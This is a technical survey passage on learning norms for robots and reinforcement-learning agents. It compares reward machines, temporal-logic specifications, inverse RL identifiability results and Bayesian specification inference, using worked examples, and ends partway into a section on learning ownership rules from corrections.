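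Three machine states (undecided, left and right) are enough for the corridor, with a penalty for switching sides. A machine with a single state is an ordinary Markov reward, so reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. As Toro Icarte and colleagues explain, a reward machine can distinguish histories only by a finite set of regular expressions. It cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room.

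Many temporal-logic formulas convert directly into reward functions. *Skill Machines* (2022) describes how to turn LTL formulas whose truth a finite run can determine into reward machines that give a reward of 1 on acceptance and 0 otherwise. The paper assumes deterministic dynamics so that the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. When outcomes are random, discounting can make these two policies differ. Suppose a safe route always succeeds in 10 steps, and a risky one succeeds half the time in 2 steps. With γ = 0.9, the safe route has an expected discounted reward of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and the risky one 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41, so the agent takes the risky route. With γ = 0.99, it takes the safe one.

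Rules with no end point are harder to express as rewards. Under G F charged ("keep returning to the charger forever"), a robot that charges ten times at the start and never again violates the rule, while one that returns every hundred steps satisfies it. Yet with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per charge, the first robot earns far more. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL because reward machines cannot express specifications over infinite sequences.

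### Degrees and trade-offs

That ranking holds for yes-or-no objectives. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) instead compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. They proved that reward machines and LTL can each express objectives the other cannot. An LTL formula scores every run 0 or 1, so it can rank policies only by their probability of satisfying the formula.

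This matters for norms about harm that adds up. Suppose route A is dry nine days in ten but crosses 20 wet cells on the tenth, while route B always crosses exactly one. Route A satisfies G ¬wet on 90% of trips, and route B never does. But A averages two wet cells a trip and B only one, so B is the more considerate route if each wet footprint makes work for the cleaner. A reward of −1 per wet cell selects B, and adding −1 per minute of delay makes avoiding one wet cell worth one minute. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost lets formulas distinguish degrees of violation too, but only by adding numbers to them.

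Markov rewards don't capture every trade-off either. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when they can express tasks that have several goals, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

Rules and rewards can also be combined. In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) use an automaton to rank whole runs by how close they come to completing a task, then learn a reward from the rankings. They argue that setting a reward machine's numbers by hand takes calibration even when the formula is known. One of their scoring rules still has two hand-set weights, although only the ranking it produces matters. For transfer, they average the values an agent has learned for each automaton transition in one environment and use the averages to rank runs in another environment with the same task.

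### One environment, many rewards

Even a reward that can express the norm may be impossible to identify from behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a result from 1999 about "reward shaping". Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step does not change the optimal policy. Over a whole run, each γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ(s) after discounting, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The total reward of every run from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount.

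A three-state example shows how this can go wrong in a new building. In the training building, a hall's left door leads to a dry room and its right door to a wet one. The robot stays in whichever room it enters. The true reward R is 1 for each step spent in the dry room. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the dry room and 0 in the hall and the wet room.

| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the left door | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
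| Taking the right door | 0 | 0 |
| Each step in the dry room | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Each step in the wet room | 0 | 0 |

Going left earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 under R and 9 immediately under R′. Going right earns nothing under either, so no demonstration in this building can distinguish the two rewards.

In a second building, the rooms are swapped. An agent with R goes right, to the dry room, but an agent that has stored R′ as "9 for the left door" goes left and stays in the wet room forever.

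The error comes from attaching the 9 to the door. If the learner had attached it to the transition from the hall into the dry room, it would have moved with the room. But the data still would not determine the reward for going through the left door into a wet room, because nobody did that in training. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, for a wide class of assumptions about how experts behave, demonstrations under one transition function cannot guarantee the right optimal policy under a different one. The paper has a similar result for a changed discount factor.

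Fu and colleagues address this by making the learned reward depend only on the state, so it cannot assign reward to doors. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected, the learned reward matches the true one up to a constant and works under any dynamics.

They tested this on two kinds of transfer. In a small maze, they moved a wall so that the agent had to go round it on the right instead of the left. Only their method with state-only rewards reached the goal consistently. They also learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The policy scored 130, against 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the original imitation policy. The learned reward therefore carried over to a very different body, but it produced a much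 worse policy than the true reward did.

The restriction to states limits which norms the method can learn. "Knock before entering" is about an action, and a reward on positions cannot express it unless the state records the knock.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Other theorems allow rewards to depend on actions but require demonstrations from more than one environment. They assume an expert who makes mistakes in a known way, choosing better actions more often than worse ones.

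Such mistakes are informative. In the earlier wet-floor example, the dry route was 2 steps longer and the wet cell carried a penalty c. Suppose the log-odds of taking the dry route equal its advantage, c − 2. A demonstrator with c = 3 then takes it about 73% of the time, and one with c = 30 almost always does, so an observer can infer c from how often the demonstrator takes the dry route. An observer can infer much less from a demonstrator who never makes mistakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) find in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their transfer guarantees weaken as the expert becomes more deterministic. It is therefore harder to learn transferable rewards this way from people who follow a norm strictly.

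Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when two experts with the same reward are enough. Even perfect knowledge of one expert's policy leaves one free number per state, corresponding to Φ. For a second expert under different dynamics, they build a matrix with one block of rows per action:

[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ  I − γ₂T₂ₐ ]

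Here I is the identity matrix, and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This rank means that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that would leave the demonstrations the same in both environments.

The two buildings with swapped rooms narrowly fail this condition because their rank is 4 and it requires 5. Demonstrations in both buildings are enough to determine which room is better. But the robot always leaves the hall after exactly one step, so we can't infer from them whether being in the hall carries a bonus or penalty. This ambiguity becomes a problem in a third building if a door jams and the robot can stay where it is.

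A learner can sometimes act optimally in a new environment without knowing the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards learned from two experts are safe to use in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In one of their tests, a grid world's state included a wind direction that the agent couldn't affect. They prove that no number of experts can determine the reward in such a world. But four experts under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern.

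The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the condition can be useless with a finite number of demonstrations. In their example, two experts in different environments prefer the same one of two states, but the learner infers the opposite preference. Actions have no effect on where the agent goes in the first environment and almost none in the second, so both experts look nearly optimal under the reversed reward, even though the rank condition holds. In a third environment where actions do matter, an agent using the learned reward seeks out the wrong state.

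What matters is how different the environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its demonstrations cannot reveal, and geometrically this set is a flat subspace. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angles between the subspaces of two environments. The first angle is always zero, because a constant is invisible everywhere, so the second angle θ is the one that counts. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any new environment the agent's loss is at most

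ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and on the expert's randomness. With only one expert, their guarantee covers only dynamics close to those of training, and more data cannot remove the part of the bound that depends on the distance.

These guarantees are loose. For the most common model of expert randomness, the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With γ = 0.9 and rewards about as large as the parameter that sets the randomness, that factor alone is e²⁰, or nearly half a billion. The pattern still held in a grid experiment. The researchers learned rewards from two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, then tested those rewards under a south wind and with the controls shifted. The stronger the training winds, and so the larger the angle, the better the rewards transferred.

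### Choosing where to watch the expert

If different environments reveal different parts of the reward, the learner should choose them carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner pick from a fixed set of environments where the expert demonstrates next. The learner first gets demonstrations from each environment in turn until its reward estimate is reliable. Then, for each environment, it computes how much the expert's behaviour would change if the reward changed slightly in each possible direction. It picks the environment that would reveal the most beyond what earlier demonstrations have shown.

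After the first phase, the bound on the worst-case loss across the set shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the total number of demonstrations, provided the learner doesn't request too many at once. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations cannot reduce that term, but a better set of environments can.

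The researchers tested the method on random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had 10 training environments and 100 demonstrations, and was then tested on 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, for training sets whose members differed from one another by similar amounts and for sets with uneven differences.

| Method | Even differences | Uneven differences |
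|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions there. On this worst-case measure, a learned reward transferred better than copied behaviour only after the learner had seen several environments, even though better transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward. Actively choosing environments mattered most when the differences were uneven, because some environments were then much more informative than others.

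In a second test, with 100 small mazes and three goals, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other cells are equally good.

In both tests, skipping the first phase gave better results, although the proof requires it. The experts were simulated and made mistakes in exactly the way the learner assumed. Each learner had a separate weight for each state and action, and such weights can't be applied to a building with different cells. The experiments therefore measure transfer to new dynamics and new walls on the same grid, not to new objects or larger buildings. The theory allows broader features such as "wet", which could carry over to those cases.

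### Do formulas escape the ambiguity?

A formula has no shaping term, but it can still have the problem of the two doors, depending on the vocabulary. Suppose the propositions are dry, wet, leftDoor and rightDoor. Every demonstration in the first building satisfies G ¬wet, but also G ¬rightDoor. The second formula, "never use the right door", is the counterpart of R′, and a robot that follows it in the second building can never reach the dry room.

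Removing the door propositions removes the ambiguity, as Fu and colleagues did by restricting rewards to states. In both cases, someone has decided in advance that the norm concerns rooms and not doors. Rolland and colleagues give a larger example for rewards, an economic model of a firm's investments with 400 states. Two experts were not enough to determine an unrestricted reward, because the condition requires a matrix of rank 799 and theirs had rank 552. The same two experts determined the reward exactly once it was restricted to a weighted sum of three known features.

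A list of candidate formulas is the same kind of restriction and carries the same risk. If the true norm is not on the list, the learner may choose a wrong rule with no sign that it is wrong. In the wet-floor example, the learner turned a mild dislike of puddles into a ban.

The ambiguity is at least easier to see with formulas, because people can read them. Someone who finds "never use the right door" listed next to "never enter a wet room" can cross out the first. The rewards that fit a set of demonstrations can't be listed this way, because they form a continuous family.

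Varied demonstrations help formula learners too. A single demonstration in the second building, where the expert goes through the right door, is enough to rule out G ¬rightDoor. Altering the environment, as Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest, would supply such demonstrations. A formula learner could also choose its own environments, as Villin and colleagues' learner does, and pick ones where the remaining formulas require different behaviour.

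Such demonstrations are easier to plan when learning rewards than when learning formulas. Rolland and colleagues' rank condition depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so a researcher can check whether two buildings are enough before collecting any demonstrations. To learn a formula, the researcher would have to check, for each pair of rival formulas, whether those formulas can be told apart in either building.

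## Inferring task specifications with probabilities over formulas

A few demonstrations usually fit many formulas, just as "never enter a wet room" and "never use the right door" both fitted the first building. A learner can respond by giving each formula a probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a formula φ after demonstrations D is proportional to

P(φ) × P(D | φ).

The first factor, the prior, is how plausible the formula was before any demonstrations. The second, the likelihood, is how probable the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were following the formula. Two research groups built learners of this kind in the late 2010s, but they made different assumptions in their likelihoods about how someone who ignored the formula would behave.

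### Three templates and a dinner table

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, build every formula from three templates.

| Template | Formula | At the dinner table |
|---|---|---|
| Something always holds | G τ | Hands stay clear of the centrepiece |
| Something must happen | π → F ω | If the meal calls for a bowl, put one out |
| One thing comes before another | π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) | If the meal calls for a large plate, put it down before the small one |

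A learned formula joins any number of these constraints with "and". People supply the propositions, the labelling function and the list of possible constraints, so the learner only has to decide which constraints to include. With one centrepiece, eight pieces of tableware and a complete order for laying them, there are still 2 × 2⁸ × 8! combinations, or about 20 million.

The prior includes each "always" and each "must happen" constraint with a probability of 0.8, so the learner treats each constraint as probably required until demonstrations suggest otherwise. Shah and colleagues tried three priors for the order of subtasks. The first allows only a single chain through all the subtasks, the second allows several separate chains with no order between them, and the third allows branching trees in which each subtask comes before everything below it.

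The likelihood favours restrictive formulas. A formula with N constraints has 2ᴺ possible patterns of true and false, and only the all-true pattern satisfies it. If every pattern is equally likely by default, a demonstration is less likely to satisfy a long formula by chance than a short one, so satisfying the long one is stronger evidence that the demonstrator was aiming for it. Each satisfying demonstration therefore contributes a factor proportional to 2ᴺ. If ten demonstrations satisfy both a three-constraint formula and a four-constraint one, the longer formula gains a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over the shorter. A demonstration that violates a formula instead contributes a small fixed factor, which Shah and colleagues chose so that one violation would cancel the support of four satisfying demonstrations.

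The method can also use demonstrations labelled unacceptable, which mainly count against formulas that would have accepted them. A formula with N constraints can fail in 2ᴺ − 1 ways, so the number of constraints hardly matters here. A one-constraint formula that correctly rejects a bad demonstration gains only about a factor of 2 over a ten-constraint formula that also rejects it.

### How well the templates worked

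In the first test, a simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional space, visiting points of interest and avoiding threats. All demonstrations were acceptable. The researchers measured the similarity between the true and learned formulas as the number of constraints they shared, divided by the number that appeared in either.

When the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order, the likelihood that favours restrictive formulas recovered the specification better than one that ignores length, which tended to yield simple, uninformative formulas. The learner eventually found the exact formula with the separate-chains prior, but had not found it after 30 demonstrations with the branching prior. When the agent could visit five points in any order, ten demonstrations were enough to make the true formula the most probable under both priors. Inference took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations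 and 90 minutes for 50.

Each demonstration had the threats in new positions. But the researchers only compared the learned formulas with other formulas, and did not have an agent act on a learned formula in a new layout.

In the second test, six people laid a real table while a motion-capture system tracked the tableware and their wrists, giving 71 demonstrations. With the separate-chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. Similarity to the true formula exceeded 90% in both the simulated and the real task. But with the branching prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula included an extra rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon, which only four demonstrations had broken.

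Nobody had asked people to place the fork first, but most did, and a learner that sees only behaviour cannot directly tell a shared habit from a shared rule. Shah and colleagues class extra rules learned from such habits as harmless because they over-constrain the task without causing incorrect behaviour. That is true at this table, but if the fork were missing, a robot with the extra rule would wait for it before laying a spoon.

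The third test used both acceptable and unacceptable examples. An expert acting as mission commander judged 24 simulated air-combat exercises against three objectives. The learner trained on 18 exercises at a time and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six. Its F1 scores, which combine how many predictions were right with how many actual cases it found, were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 for the three objectives. Recurrent neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48 because they always predicted the most common verdict. That makes them a weak baseline, and the sample of 24 exercises is small.

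The formulas were readable enough for a person to spot their errors. For the objective "lose no more than a quarter of friendly aircraft", the learner found the right limit on losses, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the enemy to lose three quarters of its fighters. Those events usually accompanied success, but the objective doesn't require them. Unacceptable examples can remove a spurious condition only if the collection includes a case that meets the condition but is judged unacceptable, or fails it but is judged acceptable.

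### Comparing demonstrators with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ask how much more often demonstrators satisfy a formula than an agent choosing its actions at random would. Let n be the number of demonstrations, p the share that satisfy the formula, and q the probability that random actions satisfy it. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula with probability p and is otherwise as random as possible. Compared with random behaviour, each satisfying demonstration is then p/q times as likely, and each violating one (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. Multiplying these factors and taking the logarithm gives the score:

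n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The bracketed term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A formula and its negation would otherwise score the same, so the method rules out any formula that demonstrators satisfy less often than they would by chance.

Take ten demonstrations and two candidate formulas:

| | Formula A | Formula B |
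|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that satisfy it | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Satisfied by chance | 30% | 80% |
| Factor for each satisfying demonstration | 0.9/0.3 = 3 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| Factor for the violating demonstration | 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 | none |
| Product | 3⁹/7 ≈ 2,812 | 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3 |
| Score (logarithm of the product) | 7.9 | 2.2 |

If the two formulas were equally plausible beforehand, A is now about 300 times as probable as B, even though one demonstration violated it. A learner that required every demonstration to satisfy the formula would have discarded A. If the tenth demonstration had also satisfied A, A's score would have been 12.0, so the violation lowered the score substantially but left A ahead of B. A would stay ahead with up to three violations in ten demonstrations.

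Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did not test this tolerance, since none of their five demonstrations was faulty. The tolerance also covers only the demonstrator's lapses, and errors in the recording can distort a rule in other ways. Fahim and colleagues, whose method allows for sensor faults, generated recordings from the rule that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. After they corrupted the recordings, their program returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied" in three of four trials. This rule forbids cooling empty rooms but does not require cooling hot, occupied ones, so a controller can satisfy it by never switching the air conditioning on.

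Calculating q exactly takes a lot of computation, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues skip it for most candidates. They arrange the formulas by implication, from "false" at one end to "true" at the other. If one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one has the lower q and therefore at least as high a score, so the search can skip the looser one. In the lava grid, the robot had 930 candidates for its additional rule. The search computed q for 172 of them, took about 95 seconds and picked the intended rule, which forbids recharging while wet.

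Two later papers relaxed the method's limits. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* replaced the list of candidates with a search through finite automata, but these were still defined over a small number of predefined propositions.

### What each likelihood gets wrong

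When every demonstration satisfies a formula, the two likelihoods have the same form. The chance-corrected score is n ln(1/q), and Shah and colleagues' likelihood gives n × N ln 2, which is the same score with q = 1/2ᴺ. In effect, they assume that each constraint would hold by chance half the time, independently of the others. With this assumption they don't need a model of the world, but it can be very inaccurate.

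Suppose ten people deliver parcels without ever stepping on the lawn. Shah and colleagues' likelihood multiplies the support for "never step on the lawn" by 1,024, whether the lawn lies across the direct route or behind the building. The chance-corrected score adds almost no support for the rule if the lawn is behind the building, because a random walker would rarely have reached it either.

The chance-corrected score has the opposite problem. Like Kasenberg and Scheutz's score, it gives little weight to prohibitions that people rarely break by accident. Because the random walker lands on a wet cell only once in a hundred steps, each dry ten-step demonstration adds just 0.1 to the score of G ¬wet, and reaching a score of 10 takes about 100 demonstrations.

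Like Kasenberg and Scheutz's state-based score, this one ignores what the demonstrator was trying to do. In SlimChance, the world where trying works 1% of the time, a demonstrator who always tries reaches the good state within ten steps in about 9.6% of recordings, compared with about 4.9% for a random agent. At those rates, the formula "eventually good" needs roughly 270 demonstrations to reach a score of 5, although the demonstrator's actions reveal the goal immediately.

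Neither likelihood can distinguish a habit of laying the fork first from a rule that requires it. If a random table-setter puts the fork down before the spoon half the time, "fork first" scores about 34 when 67 of 71 demonstrations satisfy it, and a genuine ordering rule that all 71 satisfy scores 49. Both scores are overwhelming evidence that the behaviour isn't random, but people's habits aren't random either. Comparing the behaviour with chance can't show that anyone would object to a spoon laid first.

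### Joining rules and adding rewards

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue for joining rules with "and" by treating a specification as a reward of 1 for a whole run that satisfies it and 0 for any other run. The reward for the joint specification is the smaller of the two rules' rewards, so it is 1 only when a run satisfies both rules.

Learned rewards don't combine so easily. Suppose a robot has learned from one set of demonstrations that reaching a charger is worth 10, and from another that charging while wet carries a penalty of 4. The robot is wet and next to a charger, and its discount factor is 0.9. If it adds the two rewards, charging now is worth 6. Drying off first takes k extra steps and is worth 10 × 0.9ᵏ, which is 6.6 for k = 4 and 5.9 for k = 5. So the robot follows the rule against charging while wet when the detour to the drying mat adds four steps, but breaks it when the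 detour adds five.

The designer can prevent this by composing the rewards more carefully. If charging while wet carries a penalty of at least 10, its total value is never positive, while drying off first always has positive value, so the robot dries off at any distance. The designer could also rank the objectives and let the robot pursue charging only among the policies that best satisfy the drying rule. Either fix is awkward with learned rewards because behaviour that is optimal for one reward is also optimal for ten times that reward. Rewards inferred from separate sets of demonstrations may therefore have no common scale, and the designer must supply one.

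Specifications avoid the problem of scale because each assigns a whole run either 0 or 1. A reward machine that tracks both tasks and gives a reward only when both are complete would have the same advantage. The argument therefore counts against adding up separately learned per-step rewards, but not against other kinds of reward.

Combining specifications by conjunction can also fail. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write that an agent optimising the joint specification must perform both tasks, even after the grid changes. This is true only if some course of action satisfies both, which they confirmed for the original grid. If someone removes the last drying tile, a robot that has stepped in water can never recharge without breaking the rule. Every policy then scores zero, as in the building with no dry route.

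Errors in learning make such conflicts more likely. Suppose a robot mistakes two households' habits for rules, learning "fork before spoon" from one and "spoon before fork" from the other. The conjunction of these rules forbids it to lay a table that needs both utensils. If the robot had instead learned the habits as weak preferences and added their rewards, they would roughly cancel out and it would lay the table in either order. If ten learned rules each have an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 35%.

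When specifications conflict, researchers often return to numerical scores. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) start with several handwritten formulas and learn a reward from demonstrations. The formulas are in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous quantities such as distance. Each run has a robustness value for each formula, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and grows with the margin. In their example of a conflict, a robot must reach a goal quickly while staying far from obstacles.

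Their objective adds up the robustness values and subtracts λ times the sum of their pairwise differences, to discourage uneven robustness across the rules. This produces sensible compromises between safety margins and speed, but it loses the guarantee that conjunction provides. With λ = 0.5, a run with robustness values of 6, −1 and 6 scores 11 − 7 = 4, so it ranks higher than a run with values of 1, 1 and 1, which scores 3, even though the first run breaks a rule.

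Tasks can also be combined in sequence, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. A system that trains on whole instructions needs at least Mᴷ of them to cover every sequence of K steps drawn from M behaviours, or 10,000 for four steps and ten behaviours. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. The robot learns the individual behaviours from labelled demonstrations. At deployment, a person supplies the formula that combines them. This is a form of transfer to new tasks, but a person has to write the formula, so it doesn't show that a learned norm would combine as well.

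### What templates and candidate lists leave out

Restricting the formulas makes inference possible, but it leaves some norms that the learner can't represent. Shah and colleagues' "must happen" template checks its condition once per run. A guest may ask for water several times, so the template can't express "whenever a guest asks for water, bring some", which needs G (asks → F water). It can't express the consent norm for the same reason. Their templates also have no general "either … or", so they can't express the rule that a table needs a fork or chopsticks.

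Yes-or-no specifications of any form are also poorly suited to goals such as "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that a different specification can often produce the same behaviour. For example, "win the race" gives a runner who could lose at any moment a reason to run fast.

The probabilities add up to one over the formulas the learner considers, even if the true norm isn't among them. A wrong formula can therefore have a probability of 99% merely because the others are worse, and the learner can't tell from the probabilities that the true norm is missing.

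Roy and Huang measured something close to this when they studied learning formulas by asking a teacher about runs. Their teacher can also hint at the kind of requirement, for example by saying that something is missing or in the wrong order. The learner uses a hint either to rank the candidates or to narrow the search to formulas that fit it. When the learner ranked candidates using incorrect hints, it still identified the target every time, as long as it compared all the candidates. When it used incorrect hints to narrow the search, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. It widened the search only if no formula in the narrow set fitted the teacher's answers, and a wrong formula often fitted them.

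A template is a permanent hint of the second kind. These results suggest that assumptions about a norm's form are safer in the prior, where evidence can overrule them, than in the list of candidates. But a longer list soon takes much more time and memory to generate. Allowing formulas of nine symbols instead of eight raised the number of formulas Roy and Huang's program generated from about 5 million to 31 million in one case, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Their learner also needs a teacher who never makes a mistake, because a single answer eliminates every formula that disagrees with it.

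### Learning from good behaviour alone

People who demonstrate a norm usually show only how to follow it. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that the simplest formula that accepts every good example is again "always true", while the strictest accepts only the examples and so forbids any route that nobody demonstrated. Gold proved in 1967 that, for classes of models that include finite automata, no method is guaranteed to eventually identify the right model from positive examples alone.

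Every learner therefore needs a substitute for bad examples. Kasenberg and Scheutz, like Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, use random behaviour in a known environment. Shah and colleagues use the number of constraints. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues need neither an environment nor a probability model. They look for a formula, up to a set maximum size, that accepts all the examples, such that no other formula meeting those conditions accepts strictly fewer runs.

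Several formulas can satisfy this definition, and their method returns one of them. G ¬wet and G ¬rightDoor are equally long, and neither accepts only a subset of what the other accepts. If the size limit allows only one of them, the method could return either. If it allows both together, the method ranks their conjunction above either formula alone, and the conjunction forbids both wet rooms and right-hand doors. The size limit therefore affects whether the robot may use the right door in the next building.

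In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) encountered both kinds of error on the five lava-grid demonstrations. They learn a probabilistic automaton, a finite automaton with a probability on each transition. Their program turns the demonstrations into a branching tree and then merges points from which the demonstrations continue in similar ways. The program took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the earlier method.

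With cautious merging, the automaton correctly required the robot to dry off between water and charger. It also required the robot to reach the charger exactly one step after leaving the drying mat, because the robot did so in every demonstration that used the mat. With aggressive merging, the automaton required only that the robot reach a charger. Both automata accepted all five demonstrations.

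To fix this, the researchers add a handwritten safety formula. Applying it after learning removes the unsafe transitions but distorts the remaining probabilities. Applying it during learning, by rejecting merges that would lose information about the safety rule, produced a small automaton that was both safe and more accurate. Both approaches require someone to already know the most important norms and write them down.

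More varied demonstrations would help too, but a single environment may never provide them. In a standard taxi simulation that Roy and Huang used, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger, then deliver" are different formulas, but every run that satisfies one also satisfies the other because delivery always requires a pickup. A learner could keep either formula, and nobody would notice the difference until the taxi moved to a setting where passengers may already be on board.

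Random behaviour is a poor way to expose such differences even where they exist. When Roy and Huang's learner compared only three rivals at a time, it often stopped early with a wrong formula. In the simulated environments, 60 random test runs exposed only 3 of 135 such errors. This is a concern for scores that use random behaviour as a baseline. If nearly every random run satisfies both of two formulas or neither, the formulas usually have nearly the same q, so the score must rely almost entirely on the demonstrations to separate them.

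### Probabilities inside the rule

In Shah and colleagues' work, probabilities describe the learner's uncertainty about which formula is right. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) infers formulas that themselves contain probabilities, which could express a norm such as "reach the patient within a minute at least 95% of the time". The method learns from complete probabilistic models of acceptable and unacceptable systems, so it needs much more than a few recordings.

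In Watanabe and colleagues' automaton, the probabilities represent preferences. One task was to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order while avoiding coral, with a preference for the wreck first. The program recovered the automaton's structure exactly, and its probabilities to within 0.02, from 1,000 sampled demonstrations. When the researchers moved the fish onto the robot's route to the wreck, the robot visited the fish first and still completed the task.

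They also planned with a learned automaton for the charging task on other grids, and for a robot that could move only diagonally. The plans followed the rules in each case. These experiments test transfer to new layouts and dynamics, which neither Shah and colleagues nor Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested. But they cover only a few cases, and for the charging task the researchers chose an automaton they knew was close to the true one. The result therefore shows that a nearly correct automaton transfers when the labels are right, but not how often learning produces one. The researchers describe learned rewards as fragile when the environment changes, but they did not run a reward learner on the same changes.

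The automaton's acceptance conditions also transfer differently from its preferences. Whether it accepts a run depends only on the labels, so the rule against coral keeps its meaning on any map, but the preferences also depend on distance. In the researchers' example automaton for the wreck and the fish, each step through empty water multiplies the probability of a run by 0.8, so a detour of five cells cuts it to about a third. On a larger map, this effect can outweigh the demonstrator's preference for the wreck. The planner adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities as penalties, so they are effectively step-by-step rewards and are just as sensitive to layout.

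## A robot that learns ownership norms from corrections

A learner that sees only good behaviour has to guess which acts would break the rules. A correction removes some of that guesswork, because someone objects to a particular act and often says why. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a system that learns ownership rules from such corrections and ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot.

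In one example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and is told, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The correction conveys who owns the mug, whether the robot may take it, and a general rule.

| What the speaker conveys | What the robot can store |
|---|---|
| The mug belongs to Casey | ownedBy(mug, Casey) |
| Do not pick up this mug | forbid(pickUp, mug) |
| Do not pick up Casey's things | forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey |

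Only the rule carries over to Casey's other things, and only if the robot can tell which things are Casey's.

### Rules that forbid

Every norm in the system has the form "forbid action if condition". In first-order logic, the rule against throwing away other people's things is

forbid(trash, O) :- ownedBy(O, A), isAgent(A)

or "do not throw away object O if some agent A owns it". Tan and colleagues shorten this to "forbid trash if ownedBy any". Conditions can also refer to properties such as an object's colour or the area it is in. The robot may do anything that no rule or stored permission forbids.

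The robot is often unsure who owns an object, so it calculates the probability that a rule applies. Suppose it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows of. A rule against throwing away owned objects then applies to the wallet with a probability of 0.75. The robot obeys the rule if this probability is above a threshold that the user sets.

### How a correction changes a rule

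The learner uses a form of inductive logic programming (ILP), which searches for logical rules that cover positive examples and exclude negative ones. Here, a positive example is an object on which someone has forbidden an action, and a negative example is one on which someone has allowed it. The robot gets its examples one at a time and sometimes hears a whole rule, so it revises its rules step by step.

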